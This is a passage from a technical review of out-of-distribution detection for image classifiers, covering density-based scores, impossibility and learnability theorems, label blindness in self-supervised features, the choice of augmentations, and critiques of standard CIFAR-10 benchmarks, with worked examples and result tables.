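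These examples rest on a principle that Le Lan and Dinh borrow from classification. With unlimited data, a good classifier should give a photograph the same label whether it receives raw pixels or an invertible encoding of them, since the label describes what is in the photograph. They argue that whether a photograph is anomalous should not depend on the encoding either. Some coordinates are surely better than others for finding anomalies, but choosing them requires a justification that p(x) cannot provide.

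The argument is limited to continuous densities, whereas a digital photograph is one of a finite number of possible files, and re-encoding a file does not change its probability. Le Lan and Dinh accept this, but note that the probabilities then depend on where someone set the boundaries between one value and the next. For example, coarser resolution or fewer colours would merge images that were previously distinct.

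A change of coordinates also cannot give a positive density to an image whose density is zero. If house numbers never occur in the true CIFAR-10 distribution, as Zhang and colleagues think, a perfect model would detect them in any coordinates. Le Lan and Dinh are more sceptical of such a clean separation, because adding even slight Gaussian noise to the pixels makes every density positive.

### Rare dogs and impossible dogs

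Even if everyone agreed on the coordinates, an improbable image might be acceptable. Suppose the dog park's camera now records all visitors, and out of every 10,000 photographs, two show an otterhound, a rare dog breed, and eight show a cat. A perfect model gives otterhounds a quarter of the probability of cats. The gatekeeper wants to accept otterhounds and flag cats, but any probability threshold that flags the cats also flags the otterhounds.

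Someone who knows that cats don't belong and otterhounds do can remove the cats from the training photographs. The probability of a cat then falls to zero, and a threshold just above zero accepts the otterhound and rejects the cat. But the density was supposed to make that knowledge unnecessary. A breed club that wanted to be alerted to unusual animals would keep the threshold high enough to flag the otterhound too.

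A threshold near zero doesn't help with the original folder either. Its source produced only brown dogs on grass, so a perfect model gives a brown cat on grass and a brown dog on snow the same density, zero, which suits neither employee. An imperfect model will usually give them different densities, but only because of its errors. This problem seems more basic than the likelihood paradox, since it remains even when the estimate is exact and the foreign images are completely separate from the training images.

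### What no method can guarantee

Zhang and colleagues prove that every score, not just density, fails to detect some distributions. They treat detection as a statistical test on a single image. The null hypothesis is that the image comes from the in-distribution P, and the alternative is that it comes from some other distribution Q. The score can be any function of the image, even one that uses perfect knowledge of P. If different images can share a score, there is always some Q different from P on which the test does no better than guessing.

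The proof constructs such a Q by grouping images with equal scores. Q gives each group the same total probability as P does, but puts it on different images within the group. The scores then have the same distribution under Q as under P, so at every threshold the share of OOD images that the detector catches equals its false-alarm rate, and the AUROC is 50%.

For a two-dimensional standard normal distribution, the density depends only on the distance from the centre. Zhang and colleagues rotate each point around the centre until all the points lie on a single diagonal line. The points no longer form a round cloud, but their log-densities under the original distribution have exactly the same distribution as before. Similarly, if a perfect model gives photographs of beagles and spaniels equal densities, a camera that sends only beagles produces the same scores as one that sends both.

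This is arguably not a failure in this example, since each beagle is a normal visitor. Someone who examined a whole batch of photographs could notice the missing spaniels, but the theorem covers only decisions about one image at a time. It implies that every method fails on some Q, but not that the same Q defeats every method. If P and Q share no images, for instance, a perfect density model separates them completely, because the density is positive for images from P and zero for images from Q.

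When P and Q overlap, even perfect knowledge of P may not give the best detector. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, the best score for a known alternative Q is the ratio p(x)/q(x). A wrong model of P can match this ratio's ranking of images more closely than the true density does. Zhang and colleagues demonstrated this by treating a Glow model as the true distribution, so that they knew its density exactly. They then trained a second Glow on 40,000 images generated by the first, and stopped early. With celebrity faces as the OOD images, the true density had an AUROC of 96% and the second Glow had 98%.

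Choosing a score therefore means choosing which out-distributions to detect well and which to miss. Zhang and colleagues conclude that researchers should state the out-distributions of interest before comparing methods. In the dog park example, the gatekeeper and the groundskeeper would each have to state theirs.

### What can be learned with unlimited data

Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) use learning theory to work out which assumptions are enough. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, they consider a learner that receives labelled in-distribution images and no OOD images. They specify a set of possible "domains", each pairing an in-distribution with an out-distribution, and a family of decision rules. Detection is learnable if some algorithm gets arbitrarily close to the best rule in the family as the training data grow, at a rate that holds for every domain in the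 set.

Let R_in(h) be the error of a rule h on in-distribution images and R_out(h) its error on OOD images. If a share α of the test images is OOD, the overall error is (1 − α)R_in(h) + αR_out(h). Fang and colleagues prove that learning requires the following equality for every α from 0 up to, but not including, 1:

lowest overall error = (1 − α) × lowest R_in + α × lowest R_out.

A single rule must be able to do about as well on both kinds of image as a separate rule for each kind could.

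Overlap usually breaks this condition. Suppose there are three kinds of image, A, B and C. In-distribution images are half A and half B, while OOD images are half B and half C. Accepting everything makes R_in zero, and rejecting everything makes R_out zero, so the right-hand side is zero. But any rule must either accept or reject B. If 10% of test images are OOD, accepting B gives an error of 5% and rejecting it gives 45%. If 90% are OOD, the figures swap. The learner never sees an OOD image and does not know α, so it cannot learn which choice is better from more training data.

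The set of all possible domains includes cases like this one, so Fang and colleagues conclude that detection is not learnable there for any family of rules that offers a real choice between accepting and flagging. They find that detection is still not learnable without overlap if the family has a finite VC dimension, which is the largest number of points that the rules can divide into two groups in every possible way. This second result also requires two mild conditions: for every image the family must contain a rule that flags it, and there must be no limit on how many images a rule can accept. A finite VC dimension normally guarantees that ordinary supervised learning works.

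For fully connected networks of a suitable size, however, detection without overlap is learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. With finitely many inputs, the training data eventually include every image with appreciable probability, and the detector can flag the rest. Digital photographs meet this condition only formally, since a CIFAR-10-sized image has 3,072 values with 256 levels each, which allows about 10⁷³⁹⁸ images. A more useful positive result concerns far OOD, which Fang and colleagues define as a minimum distance τ between the in-distribution and OOD images. If the input space is also closed and bounded, a nearest-neighbour detector succeeds in the limit.

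Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, relax the definition of learnability. Fang and colleagues' version is uniform, meaning that one sample size has to be large enough for every domain in the set. A non-uniform learner can keep collecting images for longer in difficult domains, as long as it eventually stops. This makes detection learnable in several more cases, but not in general. If the only assumption is that in-distribution and OOD data don't overlap, detection is not learnable even non-uniformly. If half of the test images are OOD, no algorithm can guarantee an expected error below 25% across all such domains.

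The proof uses a family of rules, each of which accepts every number between 0 and 1 except one. The family has a VC dimension of only 1, but a finite sample leaves infinitely many numbers unseen, and any of them could be the exception. The example also disproves a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever the family contains a perfect rule and suits supervised learning.

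The outcome changes if the gap τ is known, because a detector can then accept everything within τ of a training image without ever accepting an OOD image. This detector learns non-uniformly in general, and uniformly if the in-distribution images also occupy a region of limited, known size. Garov and Chaudhuri obtain the same pattern without a minimum gap when either the in-distribution or the out-distribution has a sufficiently smooth density. Their result is more interesting because it allows some near-OOD detection, for which Fang and colleagues had no general theory.

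However, these assumptions need justification. A gap between dogs and cats may exist in one feature space and not in another, and smoothness also depends on the coordinates. The theorems don't provide a way to find suitable coordinates. If the features carry no information about the relevant labels, a condition called label blindness, there may be no gap at all.

Garov and Chaudhuri also describe a general procedure in which the context enters through a list of domains. The procedure considers every domain that could have produced the training images, and accepts an image only if it is OOD in none of them. Suppose the gatekeeper applies it to the dog park's folder with a list of domains in which the OOD photographs always show cats. The procedure flags the brown cat on grass and accepts the brown dog on snow. If the groundskeeper instead lists domains in which the OOD photographs always show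 ground other than grass, it flags the dog and accepts the cat. If the list includes both kinds of domain, it flags both photographs.

### Comparing against a second distribution

Most repairs to the likelihood score divide p(x) by the density b(x) of a background distribution and treat an image as suspicious if the ratio is low. Le Lan and Dinh recommend this ratio over plain density because it does not depend on the coordinates. A change of coordinates divides both densities by the same factor, which cancels.

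In the standard normal example, suppose the background is a bell curve three times as wide as the original. The ratio is then 0.399/0.133 = 3 at the point 0 and 0.0044/0.081 = 0.055 at the point 3. Mapping everything through Φ changes all four densities but leaves both ratios the same. The ratios do depend on the choice of background, however. With a background half as wide as the original curve, the ratio is 0.5 at 0 and about 365,000 at 3, so 0 becomes the suspicious point. In an interpretation that Le Lan and Dinh credit to Bishop, plain density scoring also has a background, a uniform one that treats anomalies as equally likely at all positions in the chosen coordinates.

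Zhang and colleagues describe three background distributions that other researchers have tried. Ren and colleagues (2019) train a second model of the same type on randomly perturbed copies of the training images. Image properties that survive the perturbation affect both models and largely cancel, so the ratio depends mainly on the properties that the perturbation destroys. The designer determines these properties by choosing the type and strength of the perturbation.

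Serrà and colleagues (2020) correct for simplicity using a general image compressor. Simple images compress into small files, so subtracting the file size, in bits, from −log₂ p(x) removes the advantage that house numbers get from being simple. The correction treats simplicity as a nuisance factor, which is reasonable for recognising objects, but a textile inspector looking for patches of weave that have worn smooth may need simplicity to affect the score.

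Schirrmeister and colleagues (2020) train the second model on a large, general collection of images, such as 80 Million Tiny Images. Properties common to most photographs then cancel, and the score depends on what distinguishes the training images from the rest of the collection. The choice of collection therefore supplies context. Suppose a model of the dog park's folder spreads a little probability beyond it, as real models do. The gatekeeper chooses a reference collection with equal numbers of dogs and cats, 90% of them on grass. The groundskeeper chooses one with equal numbers of photographs on grass and on snow, 90% of them showing dogs.

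| Photograph | Probability under the park's model | Ratio with the gatekeeper's collection | Ratio with the groundskeeper's collection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown dog on grass | 0.96 | 0.96/0.45 = 2.13 | 0.96/0.45 = 2.13 |
| Brown cat on grass | 0.02 | 0.02/0.45 = 0.04 | 0.02/0.05 = 0.40 |
| Brown dog on snow | 0.02 | 0.02/0.05 = 0.40 | 0.02/0.45 = 0.04 |

The park's model gives the cat and the dog on snow equal probabilities. For the gatekeeper, the ratio makes the cat nine times more suspicious than the dog on snow, and for the groundskeeper the reverse is true. The same model of the folder works for both because each person's collection contains many examples of the change they want to detect. If a collection matched the true distribution of anomalies exactly, the ratio would be the best possible score, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma.

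A change that helps detect one kind of anomaly can make another harder to detect. Li, Wang and colleagues looked at detectors designed to improve on plain likelihood, including some that compare different layers of a single model. Many did well on the dataset pairs that had made the paradox famous, such as a model trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on house numbers. When the model was trained on house numbers instead, plain likelihood detected CIFAR-10 almost perfectly, and several of the detectors meant to improve on it did worse.

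## When do features learned without labels miss the novelty?

When a detector measures distances between features learned without labels, the surrogate task determines which properties those features record. If the task never requires the network to distinguish cats from dogs, a photograph of a cat may get the same features as one of a dog, and then no distance formula or threshold can separate them. Yang, Yu and Desell prove that this condition, label blindness, is unavoidable under certain assumptions.

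### What compressed features keep

The proof uses two quantities from information theory. The entropy H(y) measures uncertainty about y in bits; a fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. The mutual information I(x; y) is the number of bits by which knowing x reduces the uncertainty about y, and it is zero if x and y are independent.

Let x be the image, z its features and y the answer to the surrogate task. The features are sufficient if I(x; y | z) = 0, which means that someone who already has z learns nothing more about y by looking at the image. The complete image is always sufficient, so this condition alone does not make a network discard anything. Sufficient features are minimal if they can be computed from any other sufficient features, which leaves no room for anything the task doesn't need. According to a theory called the information bottleneck, training pushes networks towards minimal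 features by reducing the loss

L = I(x; z) − β I(z; y).

The first term penalizes all information in the features, the second rewards information about the task, and β sets the weight of the reward.

Suppose that every image consists of two independent bits, a shape (dog or cat) and a background (grass or snow), and that all four combinations are equally common. The surrogate task hides a corner of the image and asks the network to fill it in, which requires only the background. With β = 3, the possible features have these losses:

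| Features record | I(x; z) | I(z; y) | Loss | Sufficient? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Shape | 1 | 0 | 1 | No |
| Background | 1 | 1 | −2 | Yes |
| Both | 2 | 1 | −1 | Yes |

Recording the background alone gives the lowest loss. Adding the shape costs one bit and earns no reward.

The theorem generalises this example. If an image consists of two independent parts, x₁ and x₂, and x₁ alone determines the surrogate answer y, then the sufficient features z with the lowest loss contain no information about x₂, i.e. I(x₂; z) = 0. All sufficient features contain the same amount of information about y, so the reward term is the same for all of them. Only the penalty differs, and any information about x₂ would increase it.

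A lemma shows that selecting the training images by x₂ does not change the distribution of x₁ when the two are independent. Half of all the toy images show grass, and so do half of the dog images, so the corner-filling task is the same whether or not the training set includes cats. Yang, Yu and Desell combine the theorem and the lemma into a corollary that features learned from the selected images contain no information about x₂ or about any label that depends only on x₂. A detector trained on dogs therefore gives a cat on grass the same score as a dog on grass. If the cats and dogs have the same mix of backgrounds, its AUROC is 50%.

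The no-free-generalisation theorem of Federici and colleagues (2020) had already shown that whenever one set of features keeps less information about an image than another, the fuller set helps to predict some label that the smaller set does not. Label blindness adds a condition for identifying such labels, independence from the surrogate task. Yang, Yu and Desell conclude that no single label-free detector can work for all data. A network could avoid blindness by keeping all the information in the image, but its features would then have the same problem as raw pixels, because the distance between two images would still depend on how much weight the animal gets relative to the ground.

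### Seven facial expressions

Few properties of real photographs are perfectly independent, so Yang, Yu and Desell also consider features with a little information about the label. They use Fano's inequality, which limits how accurately anyone can guess a label y from features z:

H_b(e) + e log₂(k − 1) ≥ H(y) − I(z; y).

Here e is the error rate, k is the number of possible labels, and H_b(e) is the entropy of a yes-or-no event with probability e. For seven equally likely facial expressions, H(y) is log₂ 7, or 2.81 bits. If the features contain no information about the expression, the left side has to reach 2.81, which happens only at e = 6/7, an error rate of 86%. This is the same as for blind guessing. Half a bit of information lowers the minimum error to 51%, and one bit lowers it to 34%.

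The limit from Fano's inequality applies to naming an expression, not to noticing a new one. Suppose happy faces are missing from the training set and the features record only whether a face is happy, which is 0.59 bits of information. Someone guessing the expression from these features would be wrong five times out of seven, but a detector could flag every happy face, because all the training faces had the same feature value and happy faces have a different one. The same features would not help detect fear if that were the missing expression. Unlike Fano's limit, detection depends on what the information is about as well as how much there is. If the features contain no information about expression, detection fails too, because familiar and new expressions have the same distribution of scores.

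### Holding out a quarter of the classes

Yang, Yu and Desell tested real detectors for label blindness by randomly holding out 25% of the classes in a single dataset as OOD and training on the other 75%. They repeated this with three different splits. They call the task adjacent OOD detection, because the new images can overlap heavily with the training images. In a dataset of faces, for example, the same person might appear with a familiar expression and with an unseen one.

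The experiments used three datasets: about 36,000 faces with seven expressions, 16,185 photographs of cars in 196 classes such as "2012 Tesla Model S", and 101,000 photographs of 101 dishes. The supervised baseline was softmax confidence. The label-free detectors included a network that predicts how far an image has been rotated, a diffusion model that fills in hidden squares of the image and measures how well the result matches the original, and SimCLR. The experiments also tested CLIPN, which was trained on captioned images and compares images with class names. The table gives the average AUROC in per cent.

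| Detector | Faces | Cars | Food |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax confidence, trained with labels | 70.8 | 69.2 | 78.8 |
| SimCLR, nearest-neighbour distance | 52.0 | 52.5 | 61.1 |
| SimCLR, Mahalanobis distance | 55.0 | 52.7 | 64.4 |
| Rotation, nearest-neighbour distance | 46.1 | 51.1 | 49.7 |
| Rotation, Mahalanobis distance | 46.6 | 50.7 | 50.7 |
| Diffusion, perceptual difference | 54.7 | 53.8 | 52.9 |
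| Diffusion, pixel difference | 55.3 | 51.6 | 52.5 |
| CLIPN, best of three scores | 58.7 | 81.1 | 84.9 |

Apart from SimCLR on food, the detectors trained only on unlabelled images did little better than guessing. The supervised baseline did better, but at a threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, it still accepted 81% to 89% of the held-out ones.

CLIPN beat the supervised baseline on cars and food, where captions in its training data such as "BMW 3 Series" and "donut" accompany pictures like those in the test. On faces, its three scores ranged from 44% to 59%. Training pictures captioned "angry" often contain no human face, and one shows a fist. CLIPN's success therefore depended on whether its earlier training had covered the relevant labels.

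A low AUROC doesn't prove that the features lack information about the class. A few of their many dimensions might contain it, but differences in the other dimensions swamp it. For faces, though, Yang, Yu and Desell give some direct evidence that the information is missing. They mapped which parts of a face affected SimCLR's features and found no strong response around the eyebrows and mouth.

The results were better when the classes looked less alike. On CIFAR-10, whose classes include aeroplanes and dogs, SimCLR reached 77.6% and the supervised baseline 85.3%. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, SimCLR reached about 70% and the baseline 78.3%, while the rotation network fell to 48%.

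### How far the theorem reaches

The guarantee of failure applies only if every image outside the training classes counts as OOD. Features that record only the background might well detect a dog on sand, even though they cannot detect a cat on grass. SimCLR's results fit this pattern. When trained on faces, the nearest-neighbour version detected CIFAR-10 photographs with an AUROC of 99.7%, but its AUROC was 52% for faces with an expression absent from training.

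Yang, Yu and Desell accept label-free detection where adjacent classes are unlikely or harmless. They are harmless to a system that only has to tell sick patients from healthy ones, because it can treat a new disease like the known ones. They are unlikely in a collection of World War II aircraft, which won't acquire new classes over time as a collection of diseases can. Yang, Yu and Desell also prove that a finite random sample always has some chance of missing a class, though that chance can be tiny. A class that makes up one image in a thousand has about a 0.005% chance of being absent from 10,000 random images. But a dataset compiled today is not a random sample of future images, because it cannot contain a disease that emerges next year.

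The corollary also needs an assumption about how the network encodes classes it has never seen. Suppose the toy network trains only on dogs. One possible encoder outputs the background of every image. Another outputs the background for dogs and a third value for cats. The two encoders behave identically on the training images, so they have the same training loss and are both sufficient and minimal there, but the second detects every cat. The corollary therefore holds only if the network ignores shape in new images as it does in training images. This seems plausible for SimCLR on faces, but it is an empirical question, and it is less plausible for images very different from the training set.

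The theorem also assumes that training compresses features to the minimum. In a follow-up, *Domain Feature Collapse* (2025), Yang, Kar and colleagues acknowledge that full compression may not occur in practice. Incomplete compression would leave some information about the class in the features, making blindness less severe than the theorem predicts.

Networks can also fail to learn a property that would help with the surrogate task. *Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (2020) describes an experiment with handwritten digits superimposed on ImageNet photographs. SimCLR could match two altered copies of an image by the digit, the object or both. As the number of different digits grew, its features became better for recognising digits and much worse for recognising objects. A network trained with object labels was almost unaffected. The theorem does not cover this case, because the object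 also carried information about which copies belonged together. SimCLR favoured the digit because it was easier to learn.

Part of the cause is that the feature vector can have too few dimensions. *Which Features are Learnt by Contrastive Learning?* (2023) proves that an easy but irrelevant feature can then suppress the class, and finds that longer vectors reduce the problem. More capacity does not fully solve it, however. *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?* (2021) shows that optimising the matching task is not enough in general to prevent suppression, and that the choice of images to match affects which features the network learns.

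Training with labels can cause the opposite failure. If a network learns to tell dogs from cats and all its training photographs show grass, features that keep only what the labels require will record the animal and omit the grass. Yang, Kar and colleagues prove a version of this for datasets from a single domain, such as medical scans. At the threshold that accepts 95% of familiar images, a classifier trained on medical images also accepted 53% of handwritten digits. A pretrained network that they did not adapt to the new domain had the reverse weakness, accepting on average 0.9% of images from other domains but 79.7% of images from new classes in the same domain.

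### Choosing the transformations

Label-free detectors can do very well when their surrogate task depends on the right properties. *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style* (von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues, 2021) divides the factors behind an image into content, which the alterations leave unchanged, and style, which they may change. It proves that, under certain conditions, matching altered copies of an image, as methods such as SimCLR do, recovers the content and separates it from the style. The person who chooses the alterations therefore decides what counts as content. At the dog park, the gatekeeper could paste each animal onto random backgrounds, so that only the animal stays the same between copies. The groundskeeper would get different features from the same folder by keeping each background and pasting in random animals.

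Rafiee, Gholamipoor and Kollmann (2020), in *Unsupervised Anomaly Detection from Semantic Similarity Scores*, built a detector called SemSAD. One network finds the training image most similar to the new one, and a second determines whether the two are close enough in meaning. Trained on CIFAR-100 without labels, SemSAD detected CIFAR-10 images with an AUROC of 99.9%, whereas softmax confidence from a classifier trained with labels reached 77.1%. They write that the image transformations used in training "essentially define the semantics". In their example of a training set of white swans, the choice of transformations determines whether a black swan is OOD.

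The results depended heavily on that choice. When Rafiee and colleagues taught the second network to treat two extremely distorted copies of the same photograph as a mismatch, the average AUROC fell to 72.9%. They also warn against using mirror-image copies if all the training images face the same way. They have no obvious transformation to suggest for genomes, because it is unclear which changes to a DNA sequence would leave the organism's traits unaltered.

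The same transformation can also help or hurt depending on how the network uses it. In *CSI*, Tack, Mo and colleagues (2020) trained SimCLR on one CIFAR-10 class at a time and treated the other nine as OOD, which gave an average AUROC of 87.9%. Training the network to treat a rotated copy as the same as the original lowered this to 76.5%. Training it to treat the copy as different, and also to predict the rotation, raised the AUROC to 94.3%. Objects in CIFAR-10 are normally upright, so rotated ones are useful stand-ins for anomalies. In a test on textures, which look much the same at any angle, rotation made detection worse, while adding random noise helped.

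Tack and colleagues suggest choosing the transformation without labels, by measuring how easily an ordinary SimCLR detector can tell altered images from the originals and preferring the alteration it detects best. Rotation scored highest on CIFAR-10, with an AUROC of 85.2%. The choice still requires context, because the score measures how unusual an alteration makes the images, and users may not care about the most unusual one. Turning the grass white in the dog park's photographs would probably be easy to detect, but the gatekeeper would still want to ignore it. Someone also has to choose the candidate alterations.

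Yoo, Zhao and Akoglu (2022), in *Data Augmentation is a Hyperparameter*, tested the match between transformations and anomalies more systematically, using three detectors and 420 tasks. One detector was a denoising autoencoder, which learns to restore altered images. It should also repair an anomaly that resembles the alteration used in training, making its output differ greatly from its input. The table shows the autoencoder's AUROC (%) on CIFAR-10, with training alterations in rows and anomaly types in columns.

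| Alteration in training | Erased patch | Flipped image | Inverted colours | Another class |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased patch | 97.4 | 59.3 | 65.4 | 60.4 |
| Flipped image | 77.1 | 86.5 | 77.2 | 69.1 |
| Inverted colours | 74.6 | 66.3 | 97.0 | 69.0 |

Each artificial anomaly was easiest to detect after training on the same alteration. None of the three alterations matched anomalies from another class well, since no simple alteration turns a dog into a lorry. One exception was in house numbers, with 6 as the normal digit and 9 as the anomaly. Rotation turns a 6 into a 9, and training on rotation raised the AUROC from 54.9% to 90.3%.

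Training with a poorly matched transformation can be worse than training with none. Erasing small patches during training helped to detect small erased patches, but when the training patches were at least 60% as wide as the image, the detector did worse than an ordinary autoencoder. Average results can also obscure losses on particular classes. When aeroplanes were the normal class, training with rotation improved detection of birds and frogs but worsened detection of cars and trucks, which a detector without this training had detected easily. Yoo and colleagues criticise researchers for choosing a different transformation for each dataset without justification while calling the method unsupervised, because in real use nobody knows the anomalies in advance. When users do know which changes matter, choosing the transformation accordingly is a sensible way to give the detector that context.

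### A new class or a change of lighting?

Even a detector that notices new classes may be unable to distinguish them from harmless changes. Oda (2026) tested this in *A Shared Encoder Is Not a Shared Task*, using five known classes from CIFAR-10. Some batches contained ordinary images of these classes, some contained images of the same classes with altered colour and brightness, and some contained half images from new classes. Oda used three standard scores: softmax confidence, the Mahalanobis distance, and an energy score, which combines all of the classifier's raw outputs. The scores separated new classes from ordinary batches with an AUROC of 94% to 100%, but the AUROC was only 50% to 57% when separating new classes from batches with altered colour and brightness.

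A detector can therefore score almost perfectly on clean images while its user still can't tell whether to add a class or adjust the camera. A larger pretrained network did somewhat better. On CIFAR-100, with 50 known classes, standard scores separated new classes from altered colours with an AUROC of 65% to 68%.

Detectors that adjust their threshold to recent unlabelled images have a related problem. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) proves that such a detector cannot always determine whether normal images have become more unusual or outliers have arrived that resemble the most unusual normal ones. Both changes can produce exactly the same unlabelled images. Raising the threshold is right if the normal images have changed, but it lets the outliers through if they have arrived.

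Oda's own monitor separated new classes from altered colours with an AUROC of 99% on CIFAR-10 and 98% on CIFAR-100. But it receives the true labels for each batch, with new classes marked "other", and Oda does not present it as a fair competitor to label-free scores. It uses a decomposition from a companion paper by Oda (2026), *Separating Covariate Shift from Mechanism Change with Two Discriminators*. If Z records whether an image comes from the old or the new batch, X is the image and Y its label, then

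I(Z; X, Y) = I(Z; X) + I(Z; Y | X).

The first term on the right is the difference between the batches that can be detected from the images alone, and the second is the additional difference that can be detected when the labels are included. To estimate the second term, Oda trains one classifier to predict Z from the image and another to predict it from the image and label, then compares their errors. For example, if the images stay the same but a tenth of them get different labels, the second term is a tenth of its maximum.

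Oda argues that labels guessed by a network cannot replace real labelling, even in principle. A guess g(X) is computed from the image X, so it adds no information about Z to what the image already provides, and I(Z; g(X) | X) = 0. The argument does not apply to labels based on outside information, such as a second sensor, a human rater or an outcome that becomes known later.

The same reasoning would also rule out many true labels, because a photograph usually determines which animal it shows. True labels help Oda's monitor because it uses an encoder's features instead of complete images, and the encoder may give a new animal the same feature vector as a familiar one. Labels guessed from the same features can't separate the two animals. A second network with better features could, but only because it learned to distinguish them in training.

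## Do the usual benchmarks test for differences that matter?

Oda compared new classes with altered colours directly, but most tests of OOD detectors don't separate the two. In the usual test, researchers train on one dataset and treat images from another as OOD. The training set is often CIFAR-10, and the OOD images may be random noise, house numbers, scenes from LSUN, or objects from Tiny ImageNet, a smaller version of ImageNet with 200 classes. Hendrycks and Gimpel established this kind of test in 2016, and researchers still use it. In June 2026, *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* reported scores for CIFAR-10 against CIFAR-100, Tiny ImageNet, handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and places.

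Two datasets differ in many ways at once. An LSUN picture shows a scene instead of a CIFAR-10 object such as a frog or a lorry, but it also comes from a different source and has been cropped or shrunk to fit. A detector can score well by responding to any of these differences. Ahmed and Courville argue that low-level image statistics are enough to recognise noise, scenes and numbers. Tiny ImageNet shows objects, as CIFAR-10 does, but they include dogs, cats, frogs and birds, which are also CIFAR-10 classes, so a detector gets credit for flagging a dog as new. Each dataset also has quirks from how it was collected, and Ahmed and Courville suspect that rising scores may only reflect better recognition of these quirks. They accept that such tests have some value as a preliminary check, or for diagnosing faults like the likelihood paradox.

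### A detector that sees only pixel colours

Ahmed and Courville tried a detector with no neural network to show how little these tests require. They fitted a mixture of three Gaussians (a weighted sum of three bell curves) to the pixel values in each colour channel of CIFAR-10, and flagged images with a low likelihood. The model treats each pixel separately, so it can't represent edges or objects.

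| Images treated as OOD | Average precision (%) |
|---|---|
| Tiny ImageNet, cropped | 96.8 |
| Tiny ImageNet, resized | 99.0 |
| LSUN, resized | 99.8 |
| iSUN (more scenes) | 99.2 |
| LSUN, cropped | 58.1 |
| One CIFAR-10 class, held out of training | 11.2 |

Guessing would score about 50% on LSUN, because its test set is as large as CIFAR-10's, and about 10% on the held-out class. The colour model therefore performed close to chance in the last two rows and almost perfectly in the other four.

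The cropped LSUN images defeated it for the same reason that house numbers defeat density models: many are patches of almost uniform colour. Even so, this test doesn't require a detector to recognise scenes. Measuring only the total strength of the edges in each image gave an average precision of about 87.5%. (Of course, Ahmed and Courville chose that measurement after looking at the images.)

These results prove that a detector can score highly without recognising objects. They leave open whether the high-scoring neural detectors also relied on colour, since a network could in principle detect both colours and objects.

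### Holding out a class

Ahmed and Courville designed their own tests around practical uses. For example, a website that identifies wildlife from photographs should ask an expert about an unknown species instead of naming a known one, and a diagnostic tool should notice an unfamiliar disease. They assume that the anomalies of interest are semantic and rare, that catching them matters more than avoiding false alarms, and that nobody has examples of them in advance.

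Their default test, the held-out-class test, trains a detector on nine classes of CIFAR-10 and checks whether it flags the tenth, repeating this for every class. All the images come from one collection, so cameras, file formats and resizing differ much less between normal and abnormal images than they would across collections. Yang, Yu and Desell's adjacent test has the same design but holds out a quarter of the classes.

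The design doesn't remove every irrelevant cue. In ImageNet, ringneck snakes usually appear in somebody's hand and race cars on a track, so a detector could flag either one from the hand or the track alone. Ahmed and Courville point this out, and they hold out each class in turn partly because a single fixed split might favour a detector that exploits such a cue. They also discourage the reverse arrangement, with one class as normal and the other nine as abnormal, which Tack and colleagues later used for CSI. They argue that people who need to monitor a single kind of object usually care about subtle variations of it rather than differences as large as those between aeroplanes and frogs.

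To test finer distinctions, they propose five subsets of ImageNet: 12 breeds of hound, 10 types of car, 9 types of snake, 6 types of spider and 6 types of fungus. Each class has roughly 1,300 training images and 50 test images. They also considered beetles, but found that the labels for leaf beetles and ladybirds overlapped.

They report average precision because they consider AUROC too optimistic when anomalies are rare. Their assumptions arguably favour AUROC, though, since a user who must not miss an anomaly also cares about those far down the ranking. McDermott and colleagues later rejected the argument that rare anomalies make average precision the better choice.

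The networks in their experiments learned from the labels of the remaining classes, so they were not unsupervised detectors. Some researchers consider a held-out class an unfair test for a detector trained without labels, an objection discussed in the next section.

### Predicting rotation as a second task

A classifier can be accurate without learning what its objects look like as a whole. If only one animal in the training set has fur, the network can identify it by fur alone, and it will then confidently give the same name to any other furry animal. Ahmed and Courville expected that a second task would force the network to learn more. They added an output layer that predicts how far an image has been turned, while the rest of the network served both tasks. Training minimises

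total loss = classification loss + λ × rotation loss.

They chose the weight λ by classification accuracy on validation images, which required no anomalies. The classification layer never trained on rotated images, because that would have taught the network to ignore rotation in one task while detecting it in the other. The table shows averages over three runs, with softmax confidence as the score. STL-10 is another collection of photographs with ten classes.

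| Dataset | Guessing | Average precision, classifier alone | Average precision, with rotation | Accuracy, classifier alone | Accuracy, with rotation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 10.0 | 34.9 | 40.2 | 96.0 | 96.8 |
| STL-10 | 10.0 | 21.1 | 24.4 | 85.8 | 89.9 |
| Hounds | 8.3 | 23.9 | 24.7 | 85.1 | 85.3 |
| Cars | 10.0 | 21.5 | 21.7 | 77.2 | 76.7 |
| Snakes | 11.1 | 18.6 | 20.2 | 69.7 | 70.5 |
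| Spiders | 16.7 | 21.2 | 22.9 | 68.4 | 68.7 |
| Fungi | 16.7 | 42.6 | 44.2 | 88.2 | 88.5 |

The improvement on CIFAR-10 is clear but uneven. Average precision for held-out cats rose from 38% to 53%, while for ships it rose by one point, less than the variation between runs. Held-out cars remained hard to detect at 17%, presumably because they look like trucks. The second task made almost no difference on the hounds and the cars from ImageNet. With ODIN, a different score that rescales the classifier's outputs and slightly alters each image before scoring it, the averages for both subsets fell by a tenth of a point. One spider, *Argiope aurantia*, scored 13%, worse than guessing, with or without the second task.

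Ahmed and Courville also tried contrastive predictive coding as the second task, in which the network must pick out the correct encoding of an image patch from several candidates, given the patches above it. With a smaller network, this raised average precision from 19.9% to 22.2% on cars and from 39.2% to 42.1% on fungi, but by less than one percentage point on the other three subsets.

They then tested whether any technique that improves accuracy also improves detection. During training on CIFAR-10, they hid a random 16 × 16 square near the centre of each image, where the object usually is. Accuracy rose from 96.0% to 96.3%, while average precision for detection fell from 34.9% to 34.4%. They attribute the fall to the features becoming less semantic. But half a point is within the variation between runs, so the result is better read as a gain in accuracy without a gain in detection. This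 is still a reason not to judge a detector by its classifier's accuracy.

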